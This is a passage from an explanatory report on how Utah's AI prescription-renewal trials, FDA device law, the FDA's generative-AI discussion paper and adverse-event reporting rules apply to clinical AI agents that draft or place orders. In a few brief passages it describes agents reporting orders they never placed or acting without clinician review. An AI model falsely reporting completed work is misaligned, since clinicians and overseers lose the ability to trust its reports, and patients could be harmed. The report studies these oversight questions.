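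The state would hear of the case if the patient complained, and Doctronic must tell every user how to do that. Otherwise, the state would hear of it only if the company found out and included it in a report. If the state did investigate, it would have good evidence, because Doctronic promised to log every decision point. The log should contain the patient's answers and the Surescripts query, and show that the AI had followed its procedure. The investigators could then conclude that nobody should renew spironolactone without a recent potassium result. The office has already proposed a similar rule for chlorthalidone, another drug on the list that affects potassium, but its memo didn't extend it to spironolactone.

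The case shows where the agreement relies on the company:

| Subject | What the agreement secures | What depends on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Doctronic must report complaints and any bad outcome of which it "becomes aware" | Whether it looks for harm, and how soon it reports it |
| Accuracy | Monthly figures on approvals, denials and agreement with physicians | The judgments of its own physicians |
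| Evidence | A log of every decision, available for review | Keeping the log complete |
| Ending the trial | The office can end it at any time, for any reason | Much of the information that would give the office a reason |

The state can end the trial without first proving a violation, but to use that power well it would need a source of information besides Doctronic. For example, it could check hospital and pharmacy records for a sample of patients a few weeks after each renewal. That would probably have found the patient with high potassium even if she never complained.

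### Stricter terms, and wider plans

Utah's newer agreements address part of this problem. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state authorized an AI from Nolla Health to issue first-time prescriptions for mild acne, with doctors reviewing every case. Under the office's FAQ for this kind of trial, two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. Review can loosen only after the AI reaches 95% agreement with them and refuses every case it should. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

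The FAQ doesn't list the 24-hour rule for the renewal trials, though a blood thinner or a heart drug can do far more harm than an acne cream. The office presumably reasoned that starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one. Even where the rule applies, the company can report only the events it knows about.

Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, now have agreements for renewals. Two of the state's health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's program, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October, and the office must decide on any extension. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

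Other states may follow. Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona, which, like Texas and Delaware, has its own sandbox, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. But a state can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. The agency could reverse that choice if it considers the AI a medical device. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules too, for up to ten years.

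Another federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow an AI to qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized it. Utah has avoided that step by keeping a physician's name on each prescription. Recognizing the AI as the prescriber would describe an unsupervised renewal more accurately, but an AI has no license to revoke and no money to compensate a patient, so the law would have to hold a company or a person responsible instead.

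## When US device rules apply to an agent that acts in the record

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but federal law determines whether the company's AI is a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies that law. Among software companies, only those whose software is a device have to follow the FDA's quality rules, report certain harms and, for riskier products, show the agency that they are safe and effective before selling them.

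Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. An agent that orders potassium seems to fit that definition, but Congress excluded several kinds of medical software from it in 2016. An agent's status therefore depends mostly on whether one of those exclusions covers it.

### The software that Congress excluded

The exclusion closest to agents covers some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians alerts, recommendations or risk scores while leaving the decision to them. The law sets four conditions, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. CDS escapes device law only if its maker intends it:

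1. not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor
2. to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
3. to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
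4. to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

Two other exclusions in the same section of the law matter for agents. One covers administrative software, such as programs for billing, admissions, inventory and appointment schedules. The other covers record-keeping software that stores, transfers or displays the equivalent of a paper chart. This second exclusion applies only if health care professionals or people they supervise handle the records, the software is part of a certified product, and the software doesn't interpret or analyze the records for diagnosis or treatment.

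Each exclusion applies to a single function, not a whole product. The part of an EHR that shows the chart is outside device law, but the FDA considers a feature that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician to be a device. The government can bring clinical decision support or record-keeping software, but not administrative software, back under device law by issuing a final order that finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

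### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) software with a revised version. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger found it unusual for the agency to make changes of this size without asking for public comment (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

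The main change concerns software that makes a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, software that recommended one specific treatment failed the third condition, so developers had a reason to offer a list of options. Such software still fails that condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

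The FDA calls this enforcement discretion. It protects a developer less than the exclusion does, because the software is still legally a device and the agency could start enforcing the rules without any action by Congress.

Most of the older policy still applies. Software that analyzes scans or heart tracings is still a device, and clinicians must still be able to check the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions also remains a device, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its advice independently. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. Covington concluded that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental.

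### Three agents and four conditions

The potassium example could involve three different agents. The first drafts the order and explains it to Dr. Lee, who decides whether to sign. The second places the order without waiting for anyone's approval. The third only books follow-up appointments. The FDA hasn't ruled on any agent like these, so the answers in the table are inferred from its guidance.

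| Condition | Drafts the order, with reasons | Places the order | Books appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Met | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 3. Supports or advises a professional | Met if it offers options | Not met | Not met |
| 4. Lets the professional review the basis | Met if the reasons are good enough and there is time | Not met | Not met |
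| Likely result | Not a device, or one the FDA leaves alone | Device | Not a device, because it is administrative |

For the drafting agent, the first condition depends on where the potassium level comes from. Laboratory software that turns a chemical signal into a level is a device. An agent that reads the finished result in the EHR is using medical information, and the FDA gives a potassium result as an example of such information. Frequent readings could change this. The FDA treats a series of heart-enzyme results over 24 hours as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern is a device. But the FDA accepts that software can meet the first condition if it interprets the daily results of a basic metabolic panel, a blood test that includes potassium. An agent that checked potassium every two hours would fall between these two examples.

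The agent meets the second condition because it analyzes a test result and a dosing protocol. The third condition is harder to meet. The metabolic panel software in the FDA's example recommends several options for intravenous fluids, whereas the potassium agent drafts one order, for 20 mEq. A single dose is a specific treatment output, so the agent fails the condition unless 20 mEq is the only appropriate choice. A doctor might reasonably repeat the test first, give the potassium through a vein, or stop a drug that is causing the loss, even though the protocol allows only one answer. The agent would be more likely to meet the condition if it listed those alternatives beside the draft. The same question applies to Oracle's agent, which also proposes dosages.

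The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth condition by showing the patient information behind a recommendation and pointing out anything missing. The potassium agent could display the level of 3.3, the time of the test, the protocol and the arithmetic, and warn that it found no recent kidney test. The agency also recommends a plain description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm and what data it relied on. This description is difficult to provide for a company whose agent runs on another firm's language model, because the company may not know what data the model was trained on. Developers may use a different approach, as long as it allows an independent review.

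An agent's stated reasons are also generated text and may not reflect how it arrived at the dose. This matters little for potassium, because Dr. Lee can redo the calculation in a few seconds. It matters more in cases like the adrenal patient in *PhysicianBench*, where a doctor would have to reread much of the chart to find the mistake. The exclusion therefore fits best when the task requires little reasoning from the agent.

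The legal test also depends on whether the maker intends the software to let doctors review its reasons, and doctors may not actually review them. An agent that presented its reasons well could still stay outside device law, even if doctors missed its errors as often as they did in Biro's experiment.

The same agent could fall under FDA regulation again if it is used in urgent cases. A patient with a potassium level of 3.3 can usually wait while a doctor reads the agent's explanation, but a patient with a level of 2.3 and an irregular heartbeat can't. If the vendor markets the agent for both kinds of patient, its use for the second is probably a device function. To avoid this, the vendor could have the agent pass severe cases to a doctor without recommending a dose.

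### When nobody reviews the order first

The agent that places the order fails the third condition because it doesn't recommend anything to Dr. Lee. The order takes effect without a decision from anyone. The agent fails the fourth condition because nobody can review the basis for the order before it takes effect. It's doubtful that the agent meets the second condition either, since placing an order goes beyond displaying, analyzing or printing information. An agent loses the exclusion if it fails any one condition.

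A vendor could still make three arguments that the agent isn't a device. The first is that a professional reviews the order, since a pharmacist checks it before the patient gets the drug and the FDA counts pharmacists and nurses as health care professionals. But the pharmacist sees an order that looks like any other, often without the reasons behind it, and may trust it, as the pharmacist at UCSF did. Referrals and laboratory tests don't go through a pharmacist.

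The second argument is that Dr. Lee made the decision by asking the agent to replace potassium if it was low, and that the agent only carried out a protocol the hospital's doctors had already approved, much as a nurse does under a standing order. This is the vendor's best argument, and it is fairly convincing for a simple program that applies one rule to one number. It is weaker for an agent that chooses which result to use, interprets the protocol and decides whether the patient is an exception. The comparison with a nurse is also imperfect, because a nurse has a license and is expected to question an order that looks wrong.

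Third, the vendor could claim separate exclusions for the function that recommends a dose and the function that writes it into the record, but neither would help. The CDS exclusion requires a professional who can review the recommendation, and connecting the two functions removes that person. The record-keeping exclusion doesn't cover software that analyzes the record to treat a patient.

The FDA hasn't adopted or rejected any of these arguments. None of the examples in its guidance is software that places an order by itself, and the guidance mentions AI almost only as one possible way to produce a recommendation. The agency hasn't said how it would treat an agent that a hospital builds for its own use, such as with Epic's Agent Factory. It has long declined to treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers when they make software solely for their own practice, but a hospital system with thousands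 of doctors is a very different case.

The FDA may choose not to act even if the agent is a device. According to the guidance, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals meets the definition of a device. Doctronic's AI deals directly with patients, so the FDA's inaction in Utah doesn't establish that the AI falls outside device law.

### An agent that only books appointments

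The booking agent doesn't meet the CDS conditions either, because it doesn't advise anyone on treatment. It doesn't need to meet them, since the law's administrative exclusion lists appointment schedules.

Device law classifies software by its purpose, so a scheduling program stays outside it no matter how much harm a missed visit causes. That is convenient for vendors, but an agent that lost an appointment like the suicidal patient's in Spokane could do serious damage without the FDA being involved.

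US device rules would be more likely to apply to the agent if it began deciding which patients need to be seen first. Offering the next free slot in cardiology is administrative, but moving patients up the list because of their symptoms is a judgment about their condition. A vendor could add that feature in an ordinary update, and the hospital might not notice that the product's legal status had changed. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to reconsider the status of administrative tools that also generate clinical content.

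### Independence on one axis, harm on the other

The firm was responding to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. The ideas apply only to software that is already a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA therefore didn't address the question many developers most need answered, which is whether their product is a device.

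The FDA proposes to judge risk along two axes. One measures how independently the software acts, and the other how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring lists four positions on the first axis:

| Position | What the software does | Potassium example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information, such as a heart-risk score | Reports that the level is 3.3 |
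| Informational, action-directing | Pushes the user toward an action, such as seeking emergency care | Tells Dr. Lee to give 20 mEq |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts with a clinician overseeing it | Places the order while Dr. Lee watches for problems |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts alone | Places the order without telling anyone |

The potassium examples are not the FDA's, but according to Crowell & Moring, the agency names prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders as actions that software might take. Since the paper is only about devices, this suggests that the FDA already thinks of an agent that places orders as a device, although it doesn't commit to that view.

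An agent can go from giving information to recommending treatment to acting within a single conversation. A doctor might ask for the potassium level, then ask what to do about it, and then tell the agent to go ahead. The FDA is considering whether to assess such tools over realistic conversations rather than one answer at a time. It also regards directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it gets more specific, even if it avoids words such as "recommend".

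The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause. The FDA compares two agents that act alone. One prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat, and the other starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient. The stroke agent is riskier because a mistake could kill the patient. A routine task such as ordering potassium can still rank high if an error could cause serious harm.

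*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with an existing international standard for medical devices, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. On this reading, greater independence makes harm more likely because fewer people can catch an error. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the third position, since supervised action may be nearly as risky as autonomous action if the supervising clinician approves most of the agent's errors. A developer should therefore have to show how many errors the supervisor catches before supervision counts as lowering the agent's risk.

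### Human checkpoints before irreversible actions

The FDA is also considering testing generative AI somewhat as medicine tests doctors, with an examination followed by observed practice. The examination would consist of benchmarks, chosen from ten elements according to the product's purpose and risk. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes all ten. Several correspond to errors in patient records. One covers dosing by weight and kidney function, converting units and recognizing implausible values, skills that would have prevented the dose of 38½ Septra tablets. Another repeats a task to see whether the result changes.

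The tenth element, A.1, is for agents. It would test whether an agent keeps its plans within safe limits, recognizes when a tool has failed, and pauses for a human before an action that can't be undone.

The last requirement depends on what counts as irreversible. A hospital can cancel a potassium order until the nurse gives the drug, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. A developer might still call the order reversible and put no checkpoint before it. A more useful rule would require a checkpoint before the last step at which someone is likely to catch the error. That step might be the pharmacist's review for the 200 mEq order, but it is probably the moment of ordering for a 20 mEq order in the wrong chart.

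An agent that recognized when a tool had failed would avoid some false completions, but this wouldn't have helped in Spokane, where the EHR reported that each order had gone through. To test for that problem, a benchmark would have to include tools that wrongly report success, and it would need to check whether the agent confirms that the order arrived.

According to Innolitics, the FDA wants to test the finished product as the company intends to deploy it, not the language model alone. This is sensible because an agent's score can depend heavily on its setup. But hospitals add their own drug codes, protocols and alert settings after they buy the product, so each would still have to test its own version, as with the Leapfrog test.

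The second stage, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, has five possible forms:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it works on live cases but nobody sees or uses its output
- conversations with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- a study that follows patients over time.

Shadow deployment suits the potassium agent well. For a month, the agent could prepare orders that never reach the record, and the hospital could compare them with what its doctors ordered. A difference wouldn't always mean that the agent was wrong, so someone would have to review the disagreements. They should also review some of the agreements, since Utah's trial showed that errors can go unnoticed there. But this comparison would provide little evidence of how doctors behave once they can see the agent's drafts, and the FDA doesn't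 expect every product to need a study of that.

### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

No set of tests can cover everything an agent might encounter. The FDA therefore asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about some products if their makers monitor them more closely after they reach the market. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance.

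Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch examines one version of a product in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The cost of early studies can also bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The consultancy would benefit because its clients would reach the market sooner, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound.

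The main objection is that patients bear the uncertainty in the meantime. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, perhaps many times, and sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose that an agent places 50,000 orders a month, that one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and that clinicians review 1% of the orders:

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 dangerous orders a month

50 × 0.01 = 0.5 dangerous orders in the sample

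The reviewers would see one dangerous order every two months on average, while about 100 others went unreviewed. If they missed it, or took it for an isolated slip, the agent would continue unchanged. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of the monitoring. It recognizes that such software would need its own evaluation, and Ghafouri's results support this.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily accept weaker evidence before approval in exchange for monitoring after a product goes on sale. The agency has written that data gathered after sale could settle some open questions, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Without them, the FDA could approve products on weaker evidence without being able to enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it.

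Companies have also resisted broad monitoring duties. In comments on an earlier FDA request, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provide for monitoring and that "there is no one-size-fits all approach", according to Healthcare Dive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring work among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others. Small hospitals will have trouble doing this work if hospitals get a large share of it.

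### When someone else changes the model

An agent may behave differently after launch because its maker changed it, or because the company that supplies its language model changed the model. In the second case, the agent's maker and the hospital may not know about the change. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and which ones should need its permission in advance.

A company can already use a predetermined change control plan to describe certain future changes and have the FDA authorize them along with the original product. This works for a planned update, such as a new dosing table. Hall Render notes that the plan is harder to use when another firm decides what the next model will be. The company could instead repeat the original benchmarks after each change and compare the scores. A hospital using the potassium agent would want to see that comparison before the new model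 handles orders, and to have the change recorded in the hospital's own log.

The FDA also suggests that developers of language models could voluntarily send it a confidential file about each model. Makers of medical products could then cite that file in their applications. It might describe the model's training data, known failures, safeguards, audit logs and commitments to announce updates. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use.

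Such a file could help the FDA's reviewers, but a hospital investigating a wrong order wouldn't see it. When ONC dropped the public model cards, it argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA. If the FDA relies on confidential files, hospitals will have lost a source of information with no replacement. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

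The agency separately asks whether agents need additional tests or oversight because they act over many steps, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to review the work. It also asks how to set a passing score for a chain of related actions. Given the results of *HealthAdminBench*, a passing score for each step would be weak evidence that the right patient gets the right drug.

### More than 500 comments and one cleared product

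The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*, from RAPS, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. They came from patients, health care providers and companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs. But it doesn't want the grid to become a new classification system, and it asks the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device. It also wants clear criteria with worked examples, because two companies might otherwise place similar products in different positions on the grid.

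The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design for the categories rather than the risks. This is a fair concern for agents that place orders. If a doctor's click moved a product into a category with much lighter requirements, a vendor could add the click without making the doctor any more likely to notice a mistake. The Chamber would prefer requirements that rise gradually with risk and reflect who reviews the output before it affects a patient.

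The Chamber also writes that generative AI devices range from information tools for patients to "systems that can initiate clinical orders". It adds that the word "device" shouldn't cover software outside the legal definition, so it hasn't formally conceded that software which places orders is a device. But the industry would find it awkward to argue later that such software obviously isn't one.

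Guidance may be a long way off. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform "the development of future guidance", but gave no date. Covington expects a wait of months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later.

Until then, companies will probably look to products that the FDA has already cleared. The agency has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most came through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Once a device is cleared, later applicants can use it as the comparison for their own products.

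The most relevant clearance for agents is UpDoc's, on December 23, 2025, but accounts differ on whether the product counts as generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics calls UpDoc's product the first cleared agent to use a large language model, and describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", with a clinician supervising it.

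The two accounts are compatible if MedTech Dive meant that no generative model makes the medical decision. Innolitics describes the cleared product as containing a language model that handles the conversation, while fixed rules determine the treatment. The clearance is therefore weak support for clearing an agent whose language model chooses the dose, and weaker still for one that places the order alone.

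A potassium agent could use the same design. The language model would interpret Dr. Lee's request and find the test result, and an ordinary program would calculate the dose. The agent could then no longer turn 20 mEq into 200 through an arithmetic error, and an investigator could repeat the calculation and get the same answer. But the language model could still pick the wrong patient's result or report an order that it never placed, so those errors would need separate checks.

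## Where a report of an AI error goes

Monitoring products after they go on sale, as the FDA is considering, depends partly on people reporting what goes wrong. In August 2026, ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety and evaluates medical devices, opened its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI. The network has collected reports of device problems since 1972. ECRI said health care has no central system for tracking how often clinical AI tools produce wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient.

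Hospitals and health professionals can use the network to report, for free and in confidence, any AI tool they suspect of an error in clinical or operational work. ECRI wants to hear about near misses as well as harm. Its clinicians and engineers sort the reports by urgency and investigate them. If they believe a specific device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the problem, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. They also tell the person who filed the report what they learned, add the report to ECRI's databases and may publish an alert for other hospitals.

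ECRI could use reports from several hospitals to trace similar errors to one model, but only if each hospital knows which model its agent was running and names it in the report. ECRI also cannot require anyone to file a report or a vendor to hand over its logs.

The first AI reports had arrived by November 18, 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, also said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. He didn't give a timetable or name any participating hospitals. Because the contract concerns devices, it may not cover agents that fall outside device law.

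### A survey of safety leaders

ECRI also asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether in the past year they had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading. Of these, 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

None of these figures is an error rate. The respondents were few, people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, and nobody checked whether the outputs were wrong. Safety leaders also see few AI drafts and mostly learn of errors from others. The AI tools they encountered most often were ambient scribes, which write notes from a conversation, followed by decision support in the EHR and chatbots for clinicians. The survey therefore provides little evidence about agents that place orders.

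About 43 of the 124 hospital safety leaders couldn't tell whether they had come across an AI error. This may be the most useful result, because they are the people who should hear about such errors. Some may have found it hard to judge an output, but others may work in hospitals whose incident reports don't record whether AI was involved.

### Who must report, and by when

A report normally starts in the hospital's incident system, where a nurse or doctor describes what happened and the safety team decides what to do with it. It can then go to several outside bodies, each with its own rules.

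A report of an AI error can go to a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally listed body that collects confidential error reports from hospitals and other providers. ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices run a PSO that has gathered more than 8 million reports and is separate from ECRI's problem-reporting network. A 2005 federal law makes the reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a PSO privileged, so an injured patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them or use them in court. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's chart or other original records, such as the audit log.

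The table compares the main US routes, using California as an example of a state with its own reporting law. The federal device rules come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Route | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's incident system | Staff | Any error or near miss, under the hospital's policy | Set by the hospital | The hospital's safety team |
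| PSO | Hospitals and other providers, voluntarily | Whatever the provider chooses to send | None | The PSO, under legal privilege |
| ECRI's problem network | Providers and professionals, voluntarily | A suspected AI error, including a near miss | None | ECRI, which may alert the manufacturer and others |
| FDA rules for facilities | Hospitals, nursing homes and some outpatient facilities | A death in which a device may have played a part | 10 work days | The FDA and the manufacturer |
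| | | A serious injury of the same kind | 10 work days | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
| FDA rules for manufacturers | The device's manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases | The FDA |
| State law (California) | Hospitals | Listed events, including death or serious disability from a medication error | 5 days, or 24 hours if the danger is continuing | The state health department |

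Facilities also send the FDA a yearly summary of the deaths and serious injuries they reported. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance that encourages hospitals to report AI safety events to bodies such as PSOs, without identifying the people involved.

### If the overdose reaches the patient

Suppose the potassium agent orders 200 mEq without waiting for sign-off, a nurse gives the drug, and the patient's heart stops. An emergency team revives the patient, who spends a week in intensive care. An agent that places orders on its own is probably a medical device, so federal device rules should apply.

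The hospital has to stop the agent from repeating the overdose before anyone outside hears about it. Schabacker wants hospitals to settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management adds that someone must be responsible for overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding when it is safe to switch back on. A night-shift nurse who suspects the agent may not know who that is.

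The hospital's duty to report begins once it has information from any source that "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. A log that names the agent will provide that information on the first day. If the agent used Dr. Lee's login, the hospital may never realize it has a device event to report.

Once the hospital knows, it has ten work days to inform the manufacturer, which then has 30 calendar days to inform the FDA. If both use all the time they have, and no public holiday intervenes, the FDA learns of the injury after about six weeks:

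14 days (10 work days) + 30 days = 44 days

An agent that works in many hospitals could repeat the error many times in 44 days. Had the patient died, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA directly within ten work days. Under *§ 803.53* of the online federal code (eCFR), the manufacturer must report within five work days instead if it becomes aware that the event calls for action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". A fault that produces tenfold potassium overdoses would seem to qualify, but the manufacturer first has to recognize it as a fault.

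The manufacturer couldn't avoid reporting the injury by blaming the hospital for typing 100 instead of 10 into the protocol. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reportable event can result from user error, poor design or misleading labeling as well as from a malfunction. It may be less clear who the manufacturer is. The rules don't assign a separate duty to a firm that only supplies the language model, even though that firm may be the only one able to fix the fault. If the hospital built the agent itself, it might be both the facility and the manufacturer, but the FDA hasn't ruled on this.

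In California, the hospital would probably also have to report the overdose to the state, and sooner than to the manufacturer. But the state would receive it as a medication error, and the report might describe only what Dr. Lee appears to have ordered.

### If a nurse stops it

When the nurse refuses to give the 200 mEq, the fault in the agent is the same, but most of the reporting duties no longer apply. Hospitals don't have to report device malfunctions to anyone, although they can report them voluntarily to the FDA through its MedWatch program. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but only after learning of it.

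The FDA counts any written, electronic or oral statement that a device is deficient as a complaint, and the manufacturer has to evaluate each complaint to decide whether it must report the event. A telephone call could be enough to start that evaluation. A pharmacist who calls the vendor's support line about an agent that ordered 200 mEq instead of 20 has made a complaint, even if the pharmacist doesn't think of it as one. The vendor's support staff would also have to recognize the call as a complaint and not close the ticket as a request for help with settings.

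The FDA seems to receive few reports of near misses. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and Coiera, 2023) examined FDA reports about devices that use machine learning. The study covered 266 events over six years, according to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. A patient was harmed in 16% of them, and only 4%, or about 11, were near misses in which a user recognized the danger and stepped in. Near misses must be far more common than that in hospitals, since pharmacists and nurses intercept wrong orders as part of their daily work.

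The wrong-patient version of the error is even less likely to be reported. A pharmacist who notices a 20 mEq order in the wrong chart would naturally assume that Dr. Lee had two charts open. The pharmacist would have the order canceled and would have no reason to call the company that made the agent.

### A sepsis alert in Nevada

One near miss became public when Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described it in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure had arrived by ambulance, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

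Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing. He warned that her body might not be able to clear the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart is describing something that happened a few years earlier. A hospital spokesperson declined to comment on the case and said that AI "supports, not supersedes" staff judgment. The alert may have been right, since low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that turned the alert into an instruction to give fluids. An investigator would want to know whether the protocol had an exception for dialysis patients and whether the alert displayed it.

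No federal rule required the hospital to report the event. The FDA considers such alert software a device, but it didn't injure the woman. The software's maker would have had to report the event only if it heard about it and the alert counted as a malfunction. An alert that worked as designed would not count as one.

*Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public collection of AI failures, shows how much detail is lost when a single press article is the only source. It lists the maker of the alert as unknown, so another hospital with the same software couldn't tell from the entry that it was at risk. It dates the incident to February 17, 2026, the day the article appeared, because nobody has published the real date. Anyone who used the database to count AI incidents by year would put this one several years too late.

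### When the agent is not a device

In another version of the case, the agent only drafts the potassium order, with its reasons and some alternatives, in a form that keeps the agent outside device law. Dr. Lee signs for 200 mEq, the nurse gives it, and the patient's heart stops. The harm is the same as before, but neither the hospital nor the vendor has to report it to the FDA, and no other federal rule in the table applies. The hospital could still choose to tell a PSO or ECRI. The only mandatory report would be to the state, if state law requires one, and it would probably describe an error by Dr. Lee.

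The position is similar for software that is legally a device but for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules. A vendor that doesn't have to follow those rules in practice is unlikely to set up a department to report injuries under them.

Two other groups of errors are missing from the federal system. The first is errors by software that isn't a device. If an agent that only books appointments loses a visit, that isn't a device event, and it may not match anything on a state's list either. The second is errors in physicians' offices, where agents such as Heidi II will often work, because the FDA excludes these offices from the facilities that must report. If a false diagnosis like the one in London appeared in the records of an American family practice, the practice would have no duty to report it to the FDA, even if the software was a device.

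Basing the duty to report on what the software did rather than on its legal category would close most of these gaps. Congress could require a report whenever an agent's order or omission contributed to serious harm, and perhaps whenever someone had to intervene to prevent it. The threshold for reporting interventions would need to be high, because a hospital that had to report every draft a doctor corrected would soon stop reporting carefully.

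Europe's AI Act requires reports of only some AI errors. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to a national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. A hospital that uses the system must inform the provider immediately. But medical AI is high-risk mainly when it is a device that an outside body has to certify, and for such devices the Act itself requires reports only of fundamental rights violations. Reports of injury go through the existing device rules. A European hospital would therefore report the potassium overdose much as it would have before the Act, and an agent that isn't a device would usually fall outside both sets of rules.

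The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

### What the FDA's reports contain

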